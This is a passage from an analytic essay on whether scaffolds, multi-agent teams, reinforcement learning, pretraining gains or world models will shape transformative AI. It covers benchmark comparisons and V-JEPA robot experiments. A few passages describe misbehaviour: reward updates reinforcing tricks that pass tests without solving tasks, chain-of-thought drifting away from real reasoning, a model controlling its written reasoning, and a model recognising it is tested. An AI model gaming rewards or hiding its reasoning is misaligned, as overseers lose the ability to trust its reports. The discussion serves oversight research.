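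| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39%, hybrid | −70%, independent |

Averaged over all the teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%, which is what a developer could expect from picking a kind of team at random. A developer who picked the best option for each benchmark, whether a team or a single agent, would have gained about 6 percentage points on average. Four fifths of that gain comes from financial analysis. The figures for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are imprecise because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

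Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are separate. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in Kim and colleagues' example, it searched too narrowly.

The Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third did useful work, and the messages between them used up tokens.

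When the token budget is fixed, those messages leave far fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Dividing 4,800 reasoning tokens among those turns gives the single agent about 670 tokens per turn, the centralized team 170 and the hybrid team 110. With a much larger budget, each agent might have enough tokens left for the task itself. The Bun port had a vastly larger budget, so we can't learn much from this experiment about teams on that scale.

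Checking agents' work also seems to help. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams only 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

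Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The results in the table fit this rule only roughly. Decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 63% of the office tasks, and centralized teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was well below the threshold. The threshold comes from a regression term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. This term was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many effects at once, and they describe it as suggestive. The single agent's success rate by itself held up best, but its effect shows only that all systems do better on easier tasks.

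Their full formula picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases they held back for testing. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the formula, and it predicted scores much less accurately on a benchmark left out of the fitting. Adding two benchmarks to the original four lowered the share of variation it could predict from 51% to 37%.

Mixing models of different strengths didn't produce the diversity that Singer and Garzino Demo hope for. Among 13 mixed teams tested on the web research benchmark, the centralized ones scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralized ones scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger member. These were general-purpose models that hadn't been trained to complement one another, so specialists might do better.

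### Small teams and matched compute

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* compares teams of small models, each with one orchestrator and a few specialised sub-agents, with much larger single models on GAIA-style tasks. The teams consistently outperformed the larger models, even when the large model could use the tools directly. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, whose teams also did well when the work had separate parts, as a search for several facts often does.

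The two studies disagree about which member of a team matters most. In the small-model teams, the orchestrator's ability had the greatest effect, and letting the sub-agents reason at length added little or even hurt performance. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams did better with strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator than the other way round. Perhaps the sub-agents in the small-model teams had jobs narrow enough for a weak model.

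Beating a larger model is also different from making the best use of compute, since a team may call its small models many times. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimated the computing time of several methods, including the time needed to move a model's parameters out of memory. They used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. With one chain of reasoning per question, the model got 64.3% right. The other methods could use up to about 20 times as much compute:

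| Method | How it works | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Answer several times and take the most common answer | 68.7% |
| Debate | Several copies answer, read one another's answers and revise | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | Several copies answer, and later layers combine the answers | 71.4% |

The best team method gained 7.1 points over a single chain of reasoning, but self-consistency alone gained 4.4 points. More than half of the apparent benefit of a team can therefore come from running the model more often. The remaining 2.7 points are a better estimate of what organising the team adds. That estimate is uncertain because each score, with 1,000 questions, has a margin of error of about 3 points. The agents were all copies of one network and had no tools, so the test covered ways to organise reasoning but not ways to organise a project. Wunderlich and colleagues also found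 that a larger model without these methods could be more efficient than a small model that used them heavily.

### Why the results disagree

When METR tested Opus 4.5, it did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, it scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL, the leaderboard's standard scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected this result and several other large ones from public leaderboards. The table lists some of them beside the controlled tests.

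| Test | Model | Starting scaffold | Other scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | No clear difference |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Haiku 4.5 | mini-swe-agent | Meta-Harness | 8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.5 | SEAL | Claude Code | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | GLM-5.1 | Minimal | Full | 13 |
| GAIA, harder questions | Opus 4.7 | ReAct with browser | Planner, actor and rater | 28 |
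| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Sonnet 4.5 | HAL generalist | SWE-agent | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini | HAL generalist | SWE-agent | Nearly 48 |

Much of the variation in these gains comes from the choice of starting scaffold. The largest gains are over HAL's generalist scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of the programming tasks with it and 68% with SWE-agent, which was designed for this kind of work. That difference shows that the generalist suited these tasks badly, but not how much SWE-agent would add to a good simple loop. If "a language model alone" means a model in a plain loop with a command line, the most relevant comparisons are those that start from ReAct on METR's tasks and from mini-swe-agent, where the gains are between zero and about 8 points. The GAIA result also starts from a plain loop, but part of its 28-point gain probably comes from the better search tool.

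Some of the disagreement arises because some tests measure only accuracy and others also account for cost. METR gave its agents large token budgets and measured how long a task they could complete, so a scaffold that did the same work for less money would not have scored higher. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well an agent performs for a given price, and such a scaffold does much better on that measure. A lower price makes wide use more affordable, but it doesn't give the model new abilities.

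Scaffolds can also raise accuracy by using more compute. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among them. This raised the score from 74.7% for a single attempt to 79.4%, but used more than five times as much inference. The model alone was not tested with the same amount of compute in this comparison.

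The kind of task clearly matters too. The best evidence is in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the same models in the same kinds of team gained 81% on financial analysis and lost 50% on planning in Minecraft. Differences in baseline or budget can't explain that. But the kind of task can't explain everything, because the HAL results and the controlled three-harness experiment found very different gains on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

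The evidence seems to conflict on whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models. Liu found that the choice of parts mattered less for stronger models, and hardly at all for Haiku 4.5. Starace had predicted the same for GAIA, and results on the easier questions seemed to confirm it for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the scaffold mattered most for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three.

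How hard a task is for the model explains these results better than the model's strength alone. Opus 4.7 could already answer most of the easier questions in any scaffold, which left little to gain. Wunderlich and colleagues saw a similar pattern with one model. Their methods added 2.2 points on questions it usually got right and 9 points on those it usually got wrong. A weak model may also be unable to use the help. Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between scaffolds on the easier GAIA questions because writing a plan first made it much worse, not because another scaffold made it much better. As models improve, a given scaffold should therefore add less to a fixed set of tasks but still add a good deal on harder tasks that newer models can only just do.

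## Whether reinforcement learning will make the scaffold unnecessary

If a model skips planning or checking, developers can write those steps into the scaffold or train the model to take them without being told to. Training is slower, but it may eventually match every improvement a scaffold provides. Each scaffold would then give only a temporary advantage, and the first transformative AI could be a language model running in a plain loop.

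### Training inside the loop

Developers train an agent with reinforcement learning (RL) by running the model in the kind of agent loop it will later work in, with tools. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same environment, such as a software project with a known bug. When the model finishes or reaches a limit, a program scores the whole attempt, for example 1 if it passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails.

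An algorithm converts these scores into changes to the weights. One widely used algorithm is GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath project introduced, as loafengr recounts in *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, a history of reasoning methods. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with score *r* gets the value

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm applies this value to every token the model wrote during the attempt. A positive *A* makes those tokens more probable in the same situation, and a negative *A* makes them less probable. Developers normally exclude text from tools, because the model didn't generate it.

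*RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, says that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question during training. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*, the number of standard deviations between an attempt's reward and the mean, is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A scaffold can help by raising the success rate from zero to one in 16, which gives the training a success to reinforce.

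### From a written step to a habit

Suppose a program wrongly rejects 29 February as a date. To fix it, an early scaffold might call the model three times, first with the instruction "make a plan", then "carry out the plan", and finally "check the result".

Now developers train the model in a plain loop, where the prompt contains the bug report and nothing about planning. In one attempt, the model finds the function that handles dates, changes it to allow 29 February every fourth year, and finishes. The hidden tests include the year 2100, which is not a leap year, so the attempt scores 0. In another, the model happens to begin by listing its steps: find the function, write tests for 2028 and 2100, edit the function, and run the tests. It makes the same wrong edit, but its own test for 2100 fails, so it corrects the edit and the attempt scores 1.

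Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts include a plan and a test, and 3 of those succeed, while only 1 of the other 12 does. The values of *A* add up to +4.6 for the four attempts with a plan and −4.6 for the rest. The update therefore makes the planning tokens more likely, so more of the next attempts begin with a plan. After thousands of such tasks, the model plans and tests unprompted, although nobody rewarded planning directly. The update would also reinforce a trick that passed the hidden tests without solving the task.

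Chain-of-thought prompting was something like a scaffold that reinforcement learning made unnecessary. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step". DeepSeek then trained its R1 models by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the steps in between, and long reasoning emerged anyway. Brown's slides show accuracy and response length rising together as R1-Zero trained. Epoch AI reported an estimate that the reinforcement learning phase of R1 cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model.

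### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, described a similar pattern across AI research in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, but simpler methods that used more computation eventually beat those programs. Brown quotes the essay's conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". If hand-written procedures for agents are like hand-written chess knowledge, training will replace them too.

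The history so far fits this fairly well. loafengr divides it into three stages. People first improved reasoning by changing the wording of the prompt. Then they wrote scaffolds that sampled many solutions, searched through partial ones, ran code or fed errors back to the model. Finally, training moved some of the scaffolds' decisions into the weights. STaR, for instance, has a model write out reasoning for many problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trains the model on it. Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a tool and what to send it.

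Brown measures the progress by how long each system works on a problem. OpenAI's o1 "operated over seconds", o3 over minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad over hours. He lists scaffolds next, rather than another model, and writes that they "operate over days/weeks" today. He also writes that capabilities that "cost $1M today might cost $100 next year", and recommends expensive runs as a preview of what later models will do cheaply.

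On Brown's account, a scaffold's advantage eventually disappears, but the longest work possible at any given time still depends on one. The first transformative AI would presumably be working at the limit of what was possible at the time, so Brown's sequence supports a scaffolded system coming first more than it supports a model alone. Brown also expects "billions of persistent agents" that specialise and share knowledge. A chain of thought has to run in order, so it eventually becomes too slow, while several agents can work at once.

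Sutton's essay names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and search often takes place in the scaffold. One example comes from the start of Brown's career. In 2015 a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands, by 9.1 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per 100 hands. Its successor won in 2017, and Brown attributes much of the improvement to planning during play. His slides also show that the network in the Go program AlphaGo Zero fell short of superhuman play without search, even though it had learned from the results of the program's own searches.

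Training on the results of search had therefore not made search unnecessary. The bitter lesson is a good argument against scaffolds that prescribe how to solve a problem, but a much weaker one against scaffolds that generate many possible solutions and keep those that pass a test.

### What training leaves outside

A model can't run a Python program or store a file by itself, however long developers train it. As loafengr puts it, training can move decisions about the scaffold into the model without removing the scaffold. Even if a network learned to predict a proof checker's result with very few mistakes, people would still want the real check. Stored files are useful because they outlast the prompt, and a limit on dangerous commands has to be somewhere the model can't override it.

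These examples don't settle the question, because a model in a plain loop with a command line can already call Lean or save its notes. Training might replace the more elaborate machinery, such as schedulers, separate reviewers and fixed sequences of steps. One hint of this is that the simpler version of AlphaProof Nexus matched the full system's proofs with only a model and the Lean compiler.

People also keep inventing scaffolds. Suppose that every year somebody finds a new one worth 10 points on some benchmark, and that training makes it unnecessary a year later. The best scaffolded system would stay about 10 points ahead of the model alone, even though no single scaffold stays useful. For the lead to vanish, training has to catch up faster or people have to stop finding useful new scaffolds. Tests on GAIA's harder questions suggest that the lead hasn't vanished yet, since the choice of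 scaffold still made a large difference to Opus 4.7.

Reinforcement learning (RL) should be slowest to absorb the scaffold's work where attempts are hard to score. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot arm that takes several minutes to load a dishwasher and then yields a single result to learn from. Video editing happens entirely on a computer, but a person has to judge each cut, which is expensive. Developers can still write a sensible procedure for such work, because a scaffold doesn't need an automatic score. They are also trying to extend RL to such work. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on post-training, discusses the move from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility".

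Training a single network inside a scaffold, as OpenAI has probably done with Codex, also makes the network depend on that particular software. The network adapts to the scaffold's tool names, to how the scaffold reports errors, and to when it shortens the prompt.

### How expensive more RL would be

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. If he is right, training models with RL to do what scaffolds do now could soon become too expensive.

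The estimate starts from a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and both cover roughly a 100-fold range of compute. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord read the RL line as half as steep, so the full 60-point rise would take four factors of ten instead of two:

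- inference: 10² = 100 times as much compute
- RL: 10⁴ = 10,000 times as much compute

The rounded percentages alone would give about 4,300, so 10,000 is approximate. A later graph for o3 supports that estimate, showing that RL compute grew about 10,000-fold while accuracy rose from 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining, using earlier estimates that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. The first increases added little to total training compute because RL began as a tiny part of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining,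 another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point.

He also argued that RL helped mainly by letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one comparison. The model then does itself what a scaffold might have done with repeated calls, but the extra tokens still cost money each time the model is used.

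The data behind all this are thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 graphs, and xAI's chart suggesting that RL had caught up with pretraining had no numbers either. Most of the data points come from one company's models on school mathematics. The slope also reflects the training methods of the time, and companies have strong reasons to look for better ones and keep them secret. It may also depend on the model, since larger models learned more from the same amount of RL compute in the 2025 study of RL on mathematics.

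Comparing the two multiples can mislead, too, because a company pays for RL once and for inference on every task. Suppose the imaginary trillion-parameter model's RL stage used 10^22 FLOP and a typical task takes 10,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Multiplying RL by 10,000 takes about 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying inference by 100 takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per task, so beyond 50 million tasks the extra RL takes less compute in total. A popular product would handle that many tasks quickly. But multiplying RL by 10,000 again would take 10^30 FLOP, which nobody can afford, and Ord was warning about this situation.

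Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of ability and found an acceleration in three. The data best fit a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. This is consistent with Ord's view, since he expected large gains while RL used little compute. It also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from RL and how much from longer reasoning.

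### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Ord was also pessimistic because he believed pretraining had stalled. By November 2026 that was out of date, at least for OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own projects that the company kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

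GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to a model at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the three models typically assigned the correct next token probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

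Pachocki regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" it already has. If he is right, scaffolds and RL are alternative ways to provide the smaller part of a system's capability. A better base model then reduces the need for both, though it also makes a better component for a scaffold.

The sudden change of pace may have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would make the fall steep only for a while. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure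 of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, so it can't register anything a model learns there. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these values:

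| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. The o1 model scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o and well below o3. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the switch to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

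The cause of progress in 2026 is harder to identify because pretraining and RL improved together. An unreleased Anthropic model from November has both the company's lowest loss (0.225) and its highest capability score (186.3). But another unreleased model, from August, had a lower capability score than Opus 5.5 (175.8 against 177.4) despite its lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). 凤凰网 notes that METR also found no acceleration in the capabilities index to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

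Anthropic's progress on that index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same speed-up from large-scale RL that OpenAI had experienced a year earlier. RL is therefore the likelier explanation for the progress of 2024 and 2025, while pretraining probably contributed much more in 2026. Both put the new ability in the network and leave any given scaffold less to add, so which of them drove the progress has limited bearing on the form transformative AI will take.

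### Learning after release

Because a released model's weights normally stay fixed, an agent has to keep what it learns while working in notes. loafengr describes two early scaffolds that did this. Reflexion had a model write down what went wrong in a failed attempt and gave it those notes for the next one. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills and retrieved them for later tasks. Continual learning would instead change the model's weights based on its experience.

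In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human text is reaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, and that future agents will learn mostly from what happens when they act. These agents would have one long stream of experience rather than a series of separate conversations, and much of their reward would come from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fitter, for example, could learn over months from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

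If training a model after release worked well, it could replace the scaffold's memory. RL before release can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what a particular user or laboratory will need the agent to remember. The result would still not quite be a language model in the usual sense. A thousand copies that each learned from a different job would become a thousand different networks, and training would have no clear end. The copies could instead share one set of weights trained on all their jobs, but then what the model learned from one customer's private work would reach all the other customers.

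There are also technical obstacles. Networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, and a mistaken reward can do damage for months before anyone notices. Keeping notes avoids most of these problems, since a person can read a bad note and delete it. Another possibility is a context window so long that the agent never has to discard anything. Brown imagines a trillion-token window and models that work for months, but sees a problem for safety tests, because the only sure way to find out how such a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month. A model whose weights kept changing would pose the same problem.

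### Steps that people can follow

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, distinguished two ways to improve an agent. Developers can engineer a better scaffold, in which the model carries out steps that people understand and passes on the results in a form people can read. Or they can optimise the agent end to end, adjusting the model's weights based on the final result.

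Christiano expected the gap between immediate answers and answers produced with reasoning, tools and divided work to keep growing. He put a 50% chance on getting an obvious improvement, comparable to that from chain of thought, by dividing work so that each part of the system sees only a piece of the problem. He also predicted that agents trained end to end would keep using reasoning steps that were "superficially human-comprehensible". The word "superficially" matters for oversight because, if developers reward only correct final answers, the written reasoning can gradually stop reflecting what actually produces them. When a scaffold passes only a written plan to the next step, by contrast, the plan has to contain the information that step needs.

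Some of this drift had appeared by late 2026. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable. OpenAI also reported that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss fell. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. So better pretraining, like RL, can weaken this kind of oversight.

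Kaplan still considers heavy RL on a weaker base model the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the scoring of even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together, the ones with stronger base models misbehaved less. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test.

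Developers can keep some readable steps even when training has made them unnecessary for performance. They could require an agent to write a plan before it deletes files and have a separate model check the commands against the plan. This takes extra tokens and time, and a company whose agent scores just as well without the check will be tempted to remove it. But an engineer can read a rule in the scaffold and change it quickly, while changing a behavior in the weights takes more training and new tests to find out what else has changed.

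## Whether sensors, bodies or world models are needed

Coding agents get all their practice on a computer. Yann LeCun and other critics of language models think this leaves out something essential, because the model never sees or handles the things it writes about. The objection can mean at least three different things:

- The system needs live sensors while it works.
- Its training has to include acting and seeing the results, perhaps with a physical body.
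- It needs a different kind of network, built as a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, usually in response to actions.

A system could need any one of sensors, a body or a world model without needing the other two. A weather-forecasting program depends on live measurements but never acts on the weather. AlphaZero learned chess entirely from its own games, without a camera or a body.

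### Live sensors

Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which chatbots can't do (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). The task depends on the geometry of the scene, how the hand moves and how it touches the mug, and no stored text contains that particular mug's position. A system that cooks, drives or repairs machines therefore needs current measurements, and some movements require many every second.

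A system that writes software needs much less, because it works with files and programs, and a command line gives it up-to-date information about both. A laboratory instrument can also write its readings to a file, which the model receives as text. The need for sensors therefore depends on the work, and developers can add them without replacing the language model at the system's centre. The model could choose which mug to pick up while a separate, faster controller moves the fingers. That would be a larger system by the five questions used earlier, since it takes in more than text and probably has a second network.

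### Practice in training

Eric Xing, president of the AI university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, argues that language models gain valuable knowledge from text but not enough for practical skills, just as people can't learn to swim from theory alone (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). Yann LeCun similarly holds that intelligence starts with action rather than words, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

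This is a good argument against a model trained only on text. But reinforcement learning (RL) with tools already gives language models practice with software, which is the right kind of practice for a programmer. It won't teach them physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

Developers can partly make up for this with recordings of people's experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes startups that pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A recording shows only what happened after the movement the person made, not what a different movement would have done, so a robot probably still needs some practice of its own. Experiments with LeCun's design have begun to measure how much it needs.

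### Predicting a summary of what comes next

LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

A language model predicts tokens and a video generator predicts pixels. Much of a video can't be predicted pixel by pixel. If wind is blowing across a lawn, no model can predict the position of every blade of grass, but a model that generates pixels has to put each one somewhere. A JEPA instead turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the representation of what comes next. The network also learns how to make the representation, so it can leave out the blades of grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across the lawn.

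Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version built at Meta, where LeCun then worked. During training, software hides parts of a video. An encoder *E* turns the visible part *x* into a representation, and a predictor *P* uses this to predict the representation of the hidden parts. A second encoder *E*′ processes the complete video *y* to provide the correct answer. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to reduce the difference

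‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)‖₁

on the hidden parts. The bars with a subscript 1 mean that we subtract the two lists number by number and add up the sizes of the differences.

The encoders could easily make this difference zero without learning anything, by outputting the same numbers for every video. To guard against this, V-JEPA 2 makes *E*′ a slowly changing average of past versions of *E*, which training doesn't adjust directly. Newer versions add a term called SIGReg, which pushes the representations of different inputs to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

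The representation can be larger than the input, although people often describe it as a compressed summary. In the robot experiments, the representation of a single frame has 360,448 numbers, while the colour image has 196,608. The size matters less than the encoder's ability to ignore details that nobody could predict.

For planning, the predictor also needs to know about actions. Let *z* be the representation of the current camera image, *s* the position of the robot's arm and *z*_goal the representation of a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the action *a* that minimises

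‖*P*(*z*, *s*, *a*) − *z*_goal‖₁

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with the current state at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 1). If the predictor gives (2, 1) for moving right and (0, 1) for moving up, those results are 1 and 3 away from the goal, so the planner chooses to move right. The robot then takes a new picture and plans again. The predictor doesn't need a task-specific reward, so the planner can use the same predictor for any goal that someone can provide as a picture.

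### V-JEPA 2 on a robot

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control and records of the arm's movements. They tested the result, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded movements. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

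| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at only grasping it, although the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain this, since there were so few trials, but the robot also had more help with the longer task. The researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and switched to the next picture on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

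The same paper compares V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts representations, with Cosmos, which generates video. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to evaluate 800 possible actions in each of ten rounds and choose one. Cosmos took four minutes with only 80 per round, and it never picked up and placed either object. V-JEPA 2-AC was therefore about 150 times as fast per action evaluated, though part of the difference must come from Cosmos being a larger network.

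This is evidence that a robot can learn simple skills mostly by watching, with a small amount of physical practice. It is weaker evidence that language models need replacing, because neither competitor, Octo or Cosmos, is a frontier language model that can write and test its own control programs. Assran and colleagues also connected their encoder to a language model, making LeCun's network a component of a larger system, and the combination did very well at answering questions about videos.

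### The latest results from LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said at a 2026 conference that the company was still doing research and had no product plans to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

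Its October paper, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), deals with a weakness of V-JEPA 2. To plan a long task, the predictor must feed its own predictions back in as input, so errors accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *H-JEPA* stacks several predictors, each with its own representation and with steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which controls the movements.

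In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. A single-level planner succeeded 18% of the time, and a three-level planner succeeded 73% of the time while using less computation to plan. The higher levels had kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. The hierarchy and the more abstract representations both contributed to the improvement. A hierarchy in which all levels shared one representation succeeded a little over half as often as the full three-level planner, and planning at a single level with the more abstract representation succeeded only 22% of the time.

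More levels didn't always help. A fourth lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a third made the planner much worse at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. In tasks where a robot handles objects, the higher levels discarded little detail because everything changed at a similar speed. The paper tests planning for real robots only on recorded video. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November follow-up, lists further problems, including searches that get stuck on poor plans and mistakes at the top level that misdirect every level below.

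*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a different improvement. Balestriero, who co-supervised the H-JEPA work, trained one network both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner starts with sensible candidates instead of random ones. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. The system planned 32 times as fast and was competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations, including on physical robots.

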